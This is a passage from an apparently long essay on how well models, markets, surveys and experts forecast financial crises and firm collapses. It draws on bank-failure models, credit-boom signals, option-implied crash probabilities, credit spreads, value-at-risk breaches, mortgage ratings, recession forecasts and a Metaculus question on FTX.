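| 92% | 10% | 313 | 9,966 | 3% |
| 89% | 5.5% | 302 | 5,481 | 5% |
| 74% | 1.5% | 251 | 1,495 | 14% |
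| 51% | 0.4% | 174 | 399 | 30% |

Even the weakest of these warnings is informative, because a 3% risk is about nine times the average. A supervisor could reasonably send inspectors to all 10,279 flagged banks, even though very few were about to fail. Some of the others would fail a year or two later.

The problem is worse for sudden failures. Since 1993 about 0.03% of banks a year have failed after losing more than 7.5% of their deposits. The model ranks these banks almost as well as the others, with an area under the ROC curve of 92% when tested on later years. But when the threshold is high enough to catch only a tenth of the failures, 7% of the banks flagged for sudden failure fail that way, compared with 47% of the banks flagged for failure of any kind. The collapse of a fund like Archegos has more in common with the sudden failures.

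Scores for different kinds of event are therefore hard to compare. The credit-boom signals have a much lower score than the bank model, but more than a third of their warnings come true. That share is high partly because the definition of a boom is strict and partly because banking crises are more common. One begins within three years in about 12% of cases.

### Running the models forward

A model can fit the past well without any power to predict. If researchers test 20 useless indicators, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A fairer test is to fit the model to early data only, use it to predict the next year, add that year to the data, and repeat.

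The bank model does well in this test. Correia and colleagues fitted it to the years from 1959 to 1969 and then moved forward a year at a time. For failures within a year, the area under the curve fell only from 95.3% to 94.5%, and from 86.4% to 85.1% in the earlier period, which they tested separately. For failures within five years in the modern data, it fell from 83% to about 81%.

They also checked calibration by comparing each year's average predicted risk with the share of banks that failed. Since 1970 the two have moved almost one for one. Before 1935, the actual failure rate rose by about 1.6 percentage points for each 1-point rise in the predicted rate. The gap comes mainly from the Great Depression, when many more banks failed than their accounts implied. That fits Besley and Hennessy's point that people can judge each firm correctly but miss the danger to the whole system.

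However, one depression is weak evidence for a general rule. The model shows a much smaller gap in the 2008 crisis, although banks that the government kept open with financial assistance don't count as failures in these data. It also predicted too many failures in 1934 and 1935, partly because of how the authorities recorded banks that had closed in 1933.

The credit-boom signal still predicts crises in a weaker version of the forward test. Greenwood and colleagues recalculated the cutoffs for a boom each year from 1973, using only data available by then. With these cutoffs, a business boom raised the risk of a crisis within three years by 34 percentage points, compared with 38 in the main analysis, and a household boom raised it by 24 points, compared with 30. The test is weaker because forecasters at the time would not have had the list of crises, which Baron and colleagues published decades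 later.

Borio and Lowe reported in 2002 that fast growth in credit and asset prices preceded banking crises in 34 countries, and the historian Charles Kindleberger had described the pattern in 1978. This earlier work is a good answer to another possible objection, that later researchers chose these two measures after seeing what happened in 2008. But an influential 1999 study by Kaminsky and Reinhart had found crises hard to predict, so an economist in 2006 could have cited respectable work on either side.

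The signal's record would not have settled the argument. The evidence that household credit booms predict crises weakened just before 2008, because warnings were accumulating and no crises had followed. The same happened with business credit booms in the late 1990s. A central bank that dropped the household signal in 2006 because of its recent false alarms would have done so a year before the American crisis began.

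The 170 boom warnings also provide less evidence than 170 independent cases would, because they cluster in a few international waves. Business booms came in three waves, from 1983 to 1989, 1997 to 1999 and 2004 to 2007, and household booms in two, from 1984 to 1989 and 1999 to 2007. Greenwood and colleagues allow for this clustering in their margins of error, under which a business boom could raise the three-year risk by about 15 to 62 percentage points. A forecaster can be fairly confident that booms raise the risk of a crisis, but much less confident that the three-year risk is 40%.

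The signal also may not work in developing countries, where a household boom raised the estimated risk by only 2 percentage points. That estimate uses 106 yearly observations, too few to show whether household booms there are harmless.

### Borrowing that no dataset records

These models can use only recorded borrowing. The credit-boom model counts loans and bonds owed by households and nonfinancial businesses, so it leaves out the debts of hedge funds and the swaps that Archegos used. It would also miss much of what First Brands owed. The bank model covers only commercial banks at least three years old.

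Hidden debt can make a model miss a crisis when the hidden share of borrowing grows. If that share had always been the same, even as high as half, the researchers would have found that crises follow a smaller rise in recorded debt, and the warning would work just as well. But suppose that the hidden share grows while business borrowing rises by 12% of GDP in three years. If a tenth of that rise is hidden, recorded debt rises by 10.8% of GDP, which is above the 9% limit for a boom. If a third is hidden, recorded debt rises by only 8%, and the model gives no warning.

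Borrowers have a reason to move towards kinds of leverage that the records leave out, as Archegos did when it switched to swaps. A model fitted to decades when most borrowing was through ordinary loans may therefore be least reliable for the newest kinds of leverage.

False accounts can mislead a model even more than missing ones. If First Brands disguised loans as income, as prosecutors allege, a model that treats strong income as a sign of safety would have lowered its risk estimate as the company borrowed more.

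## What investors believe about crashes: prices, surveys and experiments

Some investors may know about borrowing that no dataset records. If they do, their fear of a collapse should show up in surveys, in the price of insurance against a crash and in the interest that lenders charge. Economists have looked in all three places, and the results conflict. People who answer surveys put the chance of a crash far above its historical frequency, but lenders have charged unusually little in the years before banking crises, when the risk was high.

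### Asking investors directly

The economist Robert Shiller has surveyed American investors since 1989. About 300 questionnaires a month now go out to wealthy individuals and institutional investors. One question asks for the probability of a "catastrophic stock market crash" in the United States within six months, like that of October 28, 1929, or October 19, 1987. The market fell 12.8% on the 1929 date and 22.6% on the 1987 date.

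In *Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys*, Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2016) compared investors' estimates of the chance of a crash with history. Kim (2016), summarizing the paper, reports that between 1989 and 2015 the average estimate of the chance of a one-day crash like those of 1929 and 1987 within six months was 19%, and the median was 10%. From 1929 to 1988, the actual rate was 1.7%. That rate comes from two crashes in about 118 half-years, so the true figure could plausibly be from 0.2% to 6%, but even 6% is far below 19%. If the average estimate had been right, there would have been about ten such crashes between 1989 and 2015, and there were none. The Dow Jones index fell 12.9% on March 16, 2020, but one crash in the 64 half-years from 1989 to 2020 is a rate of 1.6%.

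The three economists returned to the survey in *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs* (2024), which used 16,214 responses with an average answer of 19.3%. To check whether the frightening wording had raised the answers, they tested other versions on 500 people recruited online. The answers barely changed when they dropped the word "catastrophic" or when they described the crash as "of 20%" instead of citing the two dates.

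This makes it less likely that scary words explain the high answers. But a fall of 20% within six months need not happen in one day, so if people answer both versions alike, many of them may be thinking of a slower fall. Slower falls are more common than one-day crashes. Estimates from option prices between 1996 and 2020 gave an average chance of 6.2% that American shares would be at least 15% lower after six months, which is close to how often it happened. The average answer is therefore only about three times the frequency of a slower fall, compared with about eleven times the frequency of a one-day crash.

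The median answer of 10% is even closer. Shares are also more likely to be down 15% at some point in a six-month period than at the end of it, so the typical respondent may have overestimated the risk only slightly, or not at all. A minority with very high answers raised the average.

Better evidence of error is that respondents' estimates varied with events that have nothing to do with share prices. Respondents gave higher probabilities if a moderate earthquake had struck within 30 miles of them in the previous 30 days, and lower ones if a nearby shop had sold a winning ticket for a big lottery. But only about 6% of respondents had recently been near an earthquake, so earthquakes can't explain why the average is so high. Estimates were also higher when the Wall Street Journal ran gloomy articles after the market had fallen, while cheerful articles had no effect. Goetzmann and his colleagues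 attribute this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

The answers seem to reflect real fears. Respondents who gave a crash a high probability were more inclined to sell their shares, and higher crash probabilities were associated with lower flows into mutual funds.

### Reading a probability from option prices

Anyone can write down 19% at no cost. Prices may be better evidence of what investors believe, because being wrong costs them money. A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price on a fixed date, so it works as insurance against a fall. Suppose that a share index stands at 100 and that two puts expire in six months (the prices are invented):

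1. A put with a selling price of 80 costs $0.50, and one with a selling price of 79 costs $0.44.
2. An investor buys the first put and sells the second, for a net cost of 6 cents. If the index ends at 79 or below, the pair pays exactly $1. If it ends at 80 or above, the pair pays nothing.
3. Paying 6 cents for a chance of $1 is a fair bet if that chance is about 6%, ignoring interest and the small gap between 79 and 80.

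Economists call this 6% a risk-neutral probability. It equals investors' own estimate of the chance of a crash only if they value a dollar equally in good times and bad. But a dollar is worth more to them after a crash, when they have lost money elsewhere, so they will pay more for the insurance than it returns on average, as homeowners do for fire insurance. The same 6 cents could come from investors who put the chance of a crash at 6% and don't mind risk, or from investors who put it at 3% and value a dollar twice as much after a crash.

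To separate the two, economists have to assume something about how much investors dislike losses. Martin and Shi (2025), in *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile*, imagine an investor who owns the whole market and who values an extra dollar four times as much if the market halves. In general, the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to the square of the market's return. To undo this effect, they multiply each risk-neutral probability by that square and rescale the results to add up to 100%. If the market in the example can only fall 30% or rise 2%, the calculation is:

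- Crash: 6 × 0.70² = 2.9
- No crash: 94 × 1.02² = 97.8
- Corrected chance of a crash: 2.9/(2.9 + 97.8) = 2.9%

For a single share, the correction also depends on whether the share would crash with the market. Suppose option prices imply a 5% chance of a crash for Apple and the same for the market. The true chance for Apple is well below 5% if it crashes only when the market does, because insurance on Apple then pays out when money is scarce. It is slightly above 5% if Apple crashes only when the market does not. These option prices do not show which case is closer to the truth. Martin and Shi therefore calculate a lower and an upper bound on the true chance, and argue that the lower one should be more accurate because most shares fall when the market does.

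### How well the option estimates did

Martin and Shi tested these estimates on companies in the S&P 500 index, month by month from 1996 to 2022. The table compares the average estimates with how often the shares had fallen by the end of the period.

| Fall in the share price | Actual frequency | Lower bound | Risk-neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more after one month | 2.1% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
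| 20% or more after six months | 11.0% | 10.2% | 17.4% |
| 20% or more after a year | 15.2% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| 30% or more after a year | 9.3% | 7.6% | 16.7% |

The last column also shows that, ignoring interest, a contract that paid $1 if a share was down at least 20% after a year would have cost about 24 cents and paid back about 15 cents on average, a loss of more than a third. But the corrected estimates are close to the actual frequencies, and slightly too low for falls over a year. A dislike of losses can therefore explain most of what looks like exaggerated fear in the price of insurance.

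When the lower bound rose by one percentage point, the frequency of crashes also rose by about one point. The same rise in the uncorrected probability went with an average increase of about 0.7 points. The bound predicted falls of 20% within a month better than 15 company characteristics combined, including leverage, past returns and volatility. It still explained less than 6% of the variation in which shares fell. A low figure is normal for rare events, because even a forecaster who correctly gives each of 100 shares a 2% chance of falling cannot say which ones will fall.

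The uncorrected probability exaggerated the risk of a crash most during the 2008 crisis and the Covid pandemic. Martin and Shi describe this as "crying wolf". They also built models that combined the lower bound, the uncorrected probability and the 15 characteristics, and refitted them each month to recent data. After 2008 these models gave extra weight to the uncorrected probability, because crashes had just followed its high estimates. They then predicted too many crashes in the calmer years. The lower bound, which needs no fitting to past crashes, predicted better than these models over every period from one month to a year.

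This is good evidence that option traders, as a group, don't badly misjudge the chance that a large company's shares will fall. It is weaker evidence about collapses of leveraged firms, because most shares that drop 20% belong to companies in no danger of failing, and Archegos, Situational Awareness and FTX had no listed shares on which anyone could trade options.

### Cheap credit before crises

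The credit spread, the extra interest that a risky borrower pays compared with a safe one, should rise when lenders expect more defaults. In *How Credit Cycles across a Financial Crisis*, Krishnamurthy and Muir (2017) collected spreads for 19 countries over 150 years, partly from the prices of bonds that traded in London between 1869 and 1929. Because bonds were much riskier in some countries than in others, they divided each country's spread by that country's average. They examined what happened around 39 financial crises.

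In the years before a crisis, spreads were about 20% below their average and about 25% below the level that economic growth and credit growth would normally imply. A 25% gap means that a borrower who would normally pay 2 percentage points more than a safe borrower would have paid only 1.5 points more. In the year after a crisis began, spreads rose as high as 50% above average. The crises that did the most damage to the economy followed the lowest spreads.

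Lenders charged less than usual before crises, though lenders with any ability to tell risky years from safe ones should have charged more. Suppose that the chance of a crisis is 2% in half of all years and 6% in the other half, and that lenders know which is which. Three-quarters of crises then happen in the riskier years, so the average forecast in years before a crisis is 5%, above the overall average of 4%. Looking back from crises is usually an unfair way to judge a forecast, as the example of the "extremist" forecaster showed, but here it should have favored the lenders.

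Krishnamurthy and Muir also tested whether spreads could help predict crises. Crises followed more often than usual when spreads were narrow and credit was growing fast, although the evidence was weaker when they used only data available at the time. Spreads normally rise when credit grows fast, but they fell in the five years before a crisis, which suggests that lenders were eager to lend and not just that borrowers wanted to borrow more.

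However, lenders might see the risk clearly and still accept a low spread, so low spreads don't prove that they underestimated it. Muir (2019), in *Is Risk Mispriced in a Credit Boom?*, studied this possibility with data on 17 countries since 1870. The study uses an equation in which the extra return investors expect for holding a risky asset equals the amount of risk multiplied by the reward they demand per unit of risk.

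Shares normally returned about 5% more than safe assets, but only about 3% more after a fairly large rise in credit (one standard deviation), even though crashes became more likely. If the extra return drops from 5% to 3% while risk rises by a quarter, the reward for each unit of risk falls by more than half. Muir found that standard theories of changing risk appetite could not easily explain such a drop, but found no definitive evidence that investors were making a mistake. The expected return on shares was low during booms but not reliably negative, so a sufficiently bold investor could still have had good reason to hold them.

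Nozawa, an economist at the Federal Reserve, disputes that bonds are overpriced before recessions. Nozawa found that the rewards investors could expect for holding American corporate bonds largely matched those of a standard model in which bonds' riskiness varies over time. But Krishnamurthy and Muir found that their warning signs predicted only financial crises, not ordinary recessions.

### Bank shares after lending booms

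Bank shareholders provide a cleaner test than lenders, because governments often rescue a bank's depositors and creditors but seldom its shareholders. In *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk* (2017), Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong studied bank shareholders in 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012. They measured how much bank lending had grown relative to GDP over the previous three years, and counted a crash if a country's bank shares fell by more than 30% in a single quarter.

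The chance of a crash within three years was normally 19.3%, and it rose by 5.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra lending growth. If shareholders had recognised this danger, they would have paid less for bank shares during booms and earned higher returns on average, as compensation for the occasional crash. For example, a share that will be worth 110 in nine cases out of ten and 50 in the tenth is worth 104 on average. An investor who pays 98 gains 6 on average, despite the risk of losing about half, while one who ignores the bad case might pay 106 and lose 2 on average.

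Bank shareholders behaved more like the second investor. After lending booms in the top 5% by each country's earlier standards, bank shares returned 17.9% less than safe assets over two years and 37.3% less over three. A greater appetite for risk can't explain this, because even an investor indifferent to risk would choose the asset with the higher expected return. Muir accepts this result as clear evidence of mispricing, though the evidence for shares and housing in general is not clear.

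The 37.3% figure is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 8% to 66%. The booms fall into only 19 separate episodes, although the result also holds for 1950 to 2003, which excludes the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis. A stronger objection is that shareholders in 1928 or 1988 did not have nine decades of data from 20 countries. Baron and Xiong used only past figures to decide what counted as a boom, but no one at the time knew that booms of that size were followed by such losses. The shareholders underestimated the risk, but they may not have been careless with the information they had.

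This result is hard to reconcile with the option evidence, because in Martin and Shi's data shares with a higher chance of crashing earned, if anything, slightly more over the following year. The two results concern different kinds of risk. Martin and Shi mostly measured how well option prices show which shares are more likely to crash than others, with hundreds of new cases each month, whereas a bank shareholder in a lending boom has to judge a danger that threatens every bank at once and may not have appeared for decades. The periods also differ, because few countries have option prices from before the 1990s. Baron and Xiong conclude that market prices are poor early warnings of banking crises, and note that the cost of insuring American banks' debts was also low in 2006 and early 2007.

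### Learning the odds from experience

Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues found a similar conflict in a 2004 laboratory study of how people choose between gambles. Some people read a description of each gamble, such as a 10% chance of losing $32. Others saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, one for each gamble, and each press showed one possible outcome. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real. People who read the descriptions chose as if rare events were more likely than they were, while those who sampled outcomes chose as if rare events were less likely.

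This is partly because someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that comes up one time in ten. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined data from 28 publications and confirmed that people who read the odds choose differently from people who learn them by sampling. The difference is not always large. In an experiment that accompanied *Is There a Description-Experience Gap in Choices*, 48% of the choices by people who had read the odds were consistent with giving too much weight to rare events, compared with 43% for those who had sampled.

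Lenders and traders learn largely from experience, and they experience very few banking crises. At the rate of 3.6% a year in Jordà and colleagues' historical list, a banker with a ten-year career has a 69% chance of never having seen one in their own country. Crises come in waves, so just after a wave nearly everyone has seen one, but after a long calm few junior staff have. Muir's data fit this pattern, since credit booms tended to follow periods of unusually steady asset prices. By contrast, the people answering Shiller's survey have just read a description of two famous crashes.

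The comparison is imperfect. The survey describes a crash without giving its odds, so its respondents are not quite like the people who read "10%" in the laboratory. The laboratory gambles also have fixed odds and small stakes. Bankers can both read about crises and live through them, and it is hard to predict which will have more influence when people do both.

If small samples are the whole explanation, the people who sample reason correctly from what they have seen, like the outsider who gave every fund a 2% chance of failure. More information would then help them more than a warning about their biases.

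### What lenders make of silence

In theory, a lender should assume the worst about a borrower that doesn't disclose its other debts. Suppose equal numbers of firms have hidden debts of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, each can prove its true figure at no cost, and lenders know all this. The firms with no hidden debts will say so, which leaves an average of 25 among the silent ones. The firms with 10 will then look better if they disclose too, which raises the average among the rest to 30. The firms with 20 and then 30 follow, until only the firms with 40 stay silent and lenders can infer that a silent firm has hidden debts of 40.

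*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this reasoning in a laboratory game. A sender knew something that a receiver wanted to know, and could reveal it or stay silent. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' behavior fairly accurately, and those who expected receivers to be trusting withheld more.

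In the example, suppose only the firms with debts of 0 and 10 disclose them. The silent firms then owe 30 on average. A lender who assumes their average debt is the same as that of all firms will guess 20, which is a third too low. Firms can also benefit from secrecy because of this mistake, as Stiglitz argued about banks' hidden links.

This could be one reason why Credit Suisse did not insist on seeing Archegos's positions at other brokers. Lenders also get little of the feedback that made receivers in the experiment warier. If a borrower that does not disclose its positions defaults once in 50 years, a lender may profit for decades from trusting it.

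The experiment fits some cases of hidden debt better than others. A lender can learn something from a firm's silence only if an honest firm would have spoken up. Many sound funds have legitimate reasons to keep their positions secret, and if every fund keeps quiet, a lender can't learn anything about a particular fund from its silence. FTX gave its investors false information rather than staying silent, and a lender who is properly suspicious of silence can still believe false information.

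### Neglected risk and bad incentives

Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explain cheap credit in booms with a theory of neglected risk. In good times, investors ignore unlikely disasters entirely. They treat risky debts as safe, so banks create more of these debts and leverage grows. When bad news reminds investors of the disaster they had ignored, they all try to sell.

Bad news can move prices sharply when investors have ignored the risk of a crisis. Suppose a bond pays 100 in normal times and 60 in a crisis. It is worth 98.4 if the chance of a crisis is 4%, and 97.6 after news raises that chance to 6%. If investors had counted the risk from the start, the price falls by 0.8. If they had ignored it, they were paying 100, and the same news lowers the price by 2.4, three times as much. At high leverage, this difference can decide whether a fund gets a margin call. The theory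 therefore predicts low spreads before a crisis and a sudden jump when it begins, as Krishnamurthy and Muir found.

Another explanation is that bankers see the risk but have good reason to take it. Suppose a bank has 5 from its owners and 95 from insured deposits. It can make loans that have a 97% chance of gaining 1 and a 3% chance of losing 40. On average the loans lose 0.23 (0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 40). But the owners can lose no more than their 5, so they gain 0.82 on average (0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 5), and the deposit insurer bears the rest of the loss. The owners would want the bank to make these loans even if they knew the exact odds.

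In the model in *Foreseen Risks* (Gomes, Grotteria and Wachter, 2019), risky lending grows before crises even though every banker forecasts correctly. A bank that can raise cheap insured deposits for years to come lends cautiously to protect that valuable future business. When the risk of a crisis rises, the future business is worth less, so the bank's owners have less to lose by gambling and the bank makes riskier loans.

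As evidence, they point out that the share of American households who thought it was a bad time to buy a house rose sharply from 2004 and peaked in 2007. Banks, meanwhile, increased their leverage and held fewer safe assets. All twelve of the large bank holding companies they examined bought back their own shares in the run-up to the crisis. The buybacks look more like the behavior of people taking money out of a business they know is risky than of people who see no danger.

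But bankers' private decisions suggest that many of them did not expect the housing crash. Baron and Xiong cite a study by Cheng, Raina and Xiong, which found that employees who worked on mortgage securities were more likely than comparable people to buy second homes during the housing boom. They lost money as a result, and deposit insurance did not cover those losses. Baron and Xiong also cite Foote, Gerardi and Willen, who found that leading investment banks had considered a housing crash but had given it too low a probability.

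Incentives also can't explain why anyone bought bank shares during the biggest booms. If deposit insurance made risky lending profitable for shareholders, and shareholders understood this, they would have paid a fair price for the shares and earned a normal return on average, but they earned far less. Gomes and colleagues accept that some people may have neglected the risk while others exploited it. That combination fits the evidence better than either explanation alone, because bankers can gamble more easily when their shareholders don't notice.

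### Can fear be too high on average and too low in booms?

The surveys and credit markets might not conflict if people overestimate the risk most of the time and underestimate it when it is unusually high. Greenwood and colleagues' results imply that the chance of a banking crisis is about 2.4% a year in normal times and 16% after a credit boom. In the table, these figures are used as the true risk, one year in ten is assumed to follow a boom, and the two observers are invented.

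| | Normal year | Year after a boom | Average over all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of a crisis | 2.4% | 16% | 3.8% |
| Observer who never changes the forecast | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Observer who is reassured by recent calm | 9% | 4% | 8.5% |

The two findings don't contradict each other, because both observers are too pessimistic on average and too optimistic after a boom. The first observer's errors can be explained without a psychological theory, since anyone who gives the same estimate every year will underestimate the risk when it is high enough. But a lender who did this would charge the same spread before crises as at other times. Explaining why spreads fall before crises requires something like the second observer, or a greater appetite for risk among lenders.

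Some of the survey evidence supports this. Respondents' fears rose after the market had fallen and the news was bad, and the uncorrected option probabilities were also most exaggerated once a crisis was under way. People who judge the risk by recent events will be frightened after a crash and complacent after a long calm.

Shiller's survey and credit spreads cover different events and reflect the views of different people. Shiller's respondents estimate the chance of a sudden fall in American shares, while credit spreads reflect the risk that companies in many countries will default. The wealthy individuals who answer the survey also have little influence on what banks charge for loans, so the people who set prices may never have been too pessimistic. In *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs*, the gap between the survey answers and the option-based estimates averaged about 13 percentage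 points and was wider in the second half of the sample, even though both groups were judging the same stock market.

Both views existed at once in the American housing market before 2008, when households were growing more pessimistic about buying a house while banks were taking more risk. The most worried people may have stayed out of the market, so that less worried people set prices. In that case, the average citizen could fear a crash too much while the average lender feared it too little, and neither would have to change their mind during a boom.

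To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask the same lenders every few months through a whole credit boom how likely they think a crash is, and compare the answers with the terms of their loans. Shiller's survey can't do this because its respondents change each month. If the lenders' estimates fell as the boom went on, that would support neglected risk. If the estimates rose while the loans got cheaper, the lenders would be knowingly taking the risk.

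## Forecasts that were scored

Few lenders record how likely they think a crash is, but big banks forecast their own trading losses every day. Rating agencies, economists and forecasting websites have also left records that anyone can compare with what happened. With written forecasts, researchers don't have to infer beliefs from prices. But even thousands of forecasts may cover only one or two crises.

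### Banks' daily loss limits

Value at risk (VaR) is a loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1%. In a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed an accurate 1% VaR two or three times. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared the daily VaR of five large, unnamed American banks with their trading results from the early 2000s through the 2008 crisis.

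| Bank | Days over the limit before June 2007 | Days over the limit from June 2007 | The later rate, in days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 25 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 8 or 9 |
| 4 | 0% | 5.1% | 13 |
| 5 | Too little data | 2.7% | 7 |

The limits were too high for years and then far too low. These errors roughly cancelled out over the whole period, and at four of the five banks the total number of breaches was statistically compatible with a 1% rate. Someone who checked only the average would have judged those banks' limits well calibrated, although almost all the breaches came during the crisis.

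In an extreme case, the Swiss bank UBS had 16 breaches of its 1% limit in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, an article on Risk.net. An accurate limit would have produced about 22 breaches between the start of 1999 and September 2007, so UBS had fewer than expected even after that quarter.

The usual method for setting the limits explains much of the delay. Three of the five American banks applied the price changes of past days to their current holdings and looked for the loss that only 1% of those days would have exceeded. With three years of data, or 750 days, that is roughly the eighth-worst loss, which is mild if those years were calm. When turmoil begins, the limit fully reflects it only after about eight very bad days. If one day in ten is that bad, this takes about 80 trading days, or four months. O'Brien and Szerszen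 found that the banks' actual limits also took months to adjust.

A model that reacts faster would have done better. O'Brien and Szerszen used the banks' own past trading results to test one called GARCH, which forecasts large swings tomorrow if there were large swings today. Losses exceeded its limits on 0.7 to 1.1% of days before the crisis and on 2.4 to 3.4% during it. The banks could have avoided some of their errors with data they already had, but even the faster model underestimated the risk during the crisis.

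Banks also have reason to set cautious limits in calm times, because too many breaches can force them to hold more capital. This happened to Goldman Sachs after three breaches in one quarter, according to *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*. The limits also look more cautious than they are, because reported trading income includes fees that the limits don't cover.

O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) showed in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* that large American banks' limits became cautious again after the crisis. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, found much the same for seven international banks, though some of these banks stayed too cautious even during the crisis. The pandemic then caused a record 207 breaches at American banks in the first quarter of 2020. The panic over tariffs in the second quarter of 2025 caused 34, the most since early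 2020, according to *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*.

The number of days on which a bank's trading losses breached its estimated limit was a poor guide to whether it would fail. In the third quarter of 2007, Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt a year later, had three breaches of a limit that losses should exceed on 5% of days. That is about what an accurate limit would produce in 63 trading days. Goldman Sachs, which survived, had five.

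### Ratings of mortgage debt

A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will default. Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and sold them in slices. The lowest slices took the first losses, and the highest ones, usually rated AAA, were supposed to be almost perfectly safe. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) compares the three-year default rates that the rating agency S&P assumed in June 2006 with the defaults recorded by July 2009 on securities issued from 2005 to 2007 and backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records.

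| Rating | Assumed default rate | Actual default rate | Actual divided by assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% | 76 |

The comparison is a little rough because some of the securities were more than four years old by July 2009 and others were only about two, but that difference in age could not produce an error of more than a hundredfold.

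S&P reported that by mid-September 2007 only 0.04% of the mortgage securities it had first rated AAA had ever defaulted, and 1.09% of those first rated BBB, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee report. The figures also cover securities that weren't subprime, but an investor who checked the ratings against past defaults that month would have found little to worry about.

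Although many securities defaulted, they provide few independent tests of the ratings, because house prices fell across much of the country at once. Banks also packaged the BBB slices of many securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which had AAA slices of their own. In rating these, the agencies made the related mistake of underestimating how likely the BBB slices were to default together. Suppose a CDO holds 100 BBB slices, each with a 5% chance of defaulting, and its top slice loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is less than one in a million. If the 100 slices either all default or all survive, it is 5%.

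Real slices fall in between, so the rating depended on an assumed correlation, measured on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). The agencies' models used about 0.3. MacKenzie interviewed specialists who had made a rough check before the crisis and got about 0.8. But these CDOs were another group's responsibility, and the specialists never wrote up the result.

The honesty of the ratings as forecasts is disputed, since the banks that issued the securities also paid to have them rated. Griffin and Tang found that before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDO notes met only the agency's own default standard for AA. Emails released by the Senate showed pressure to keep market share and some private doubts.

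MacKenzie nevertheless found no clear evidence that the agencies saw the danger in these CDOs and ignored it for the fees. He also notes that the loosening of standards was small compared with the errors in the table. Between mid-2005 and mid-2007, the part of a typical subprime deal rated below AAA shrank from about 24% to 19%. S&P used the assumed rates in the table in its own model, so they are better evidence of what it believed than the letter grades are.

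### Recessions that economists missed, and one that never came

Recessions are milder than financial collapses, but the record of forecasting them is much longer because economists forecast growth for dozens of countries every year. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined the average private forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a year in which a country's output fell, which gave them 153 recession years and 1,153 other years.

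| Date of the forecast | Recessions forecast | False alarms | Share of recession forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% |

With the year nearly over, economists had still not recognised 35 of the 153 recessions. The IMF did no better, and excluding recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that, over a longer period, the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of slumps by the spring of the year in which they occurred.

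These figures are weaker evidence that experts underestimate bad events than they appear, because they are forecasts of growth and not probabilities. An economist who sees a 30% chance that output will fall 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow 3% may publish the average, which is growth of 1.5%. That is not a recession forecast, even though the economist thinks a recession is quite likely. Two-fifths of the early recession forecasts were right, which suggests that economists forecast a recession only when they were fairly sure.

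In recession years, economists cut their growth forecasts month after month in small steps. If they had taken in all the news at once, nobody could have guessed the direction of the next revision from the last one. They were just as slow to recognise booms, and in December of a boom year their forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. Their main fault seems to be a reluctance to forecast growth far from normal in either direction, which would make them underestimate collapses even if they weren't especially optimistic.

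In 2023 economists made the opposite mistake: they expected an American recession that did not come. *Economic pessimists' bet on a 2023 recession failed* (Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz, 2023) reports that the consensus put the odds at 65% for most of that year. *Why So Many Economists Were Wrong About Recession* (Cowen, 2023) cites a poll in which 85% of economists predicted a recession, and a forecast two months earlier that put the chance at 100%.

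A 65% forecast should fail about one time in three, so this miss is weak evidence about whether the consensus was reasonable. The 100% forecast, however, earns an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. The economist Steve Hanke had predicted a recession starting in late 2023. In a reply quoted in *Whassup with those economists who predicted a recession that then didn’t happen?* (2024), he stood by the money-supply model behind the forecast and said only the timing was off. Under the model's assumptions, the extra money created during the pandemic would run out by late 2023.

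### The 2% forecast for FTX

Forecasts about a named firm are rarer. In May 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *Will FTX default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets*, with a default by the end of 2022 counting as "yes". The combined forecast of 39 forecasters was 2%, with a range from 1% to 5%. The question closed to new forecasts on March 22, 2022, and resolved as "yes" on November 14, three days after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

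Metaculus closed this question to new forecasts in March 2022, before the crypto crash that May and the leak of Alameda's balance sheet. In the later debate, people cited a forecast of 1.3% as if Metaculus had still been giving it in late 2022. The 2% reflects what a small group thought in the spring, with about nine months to go.

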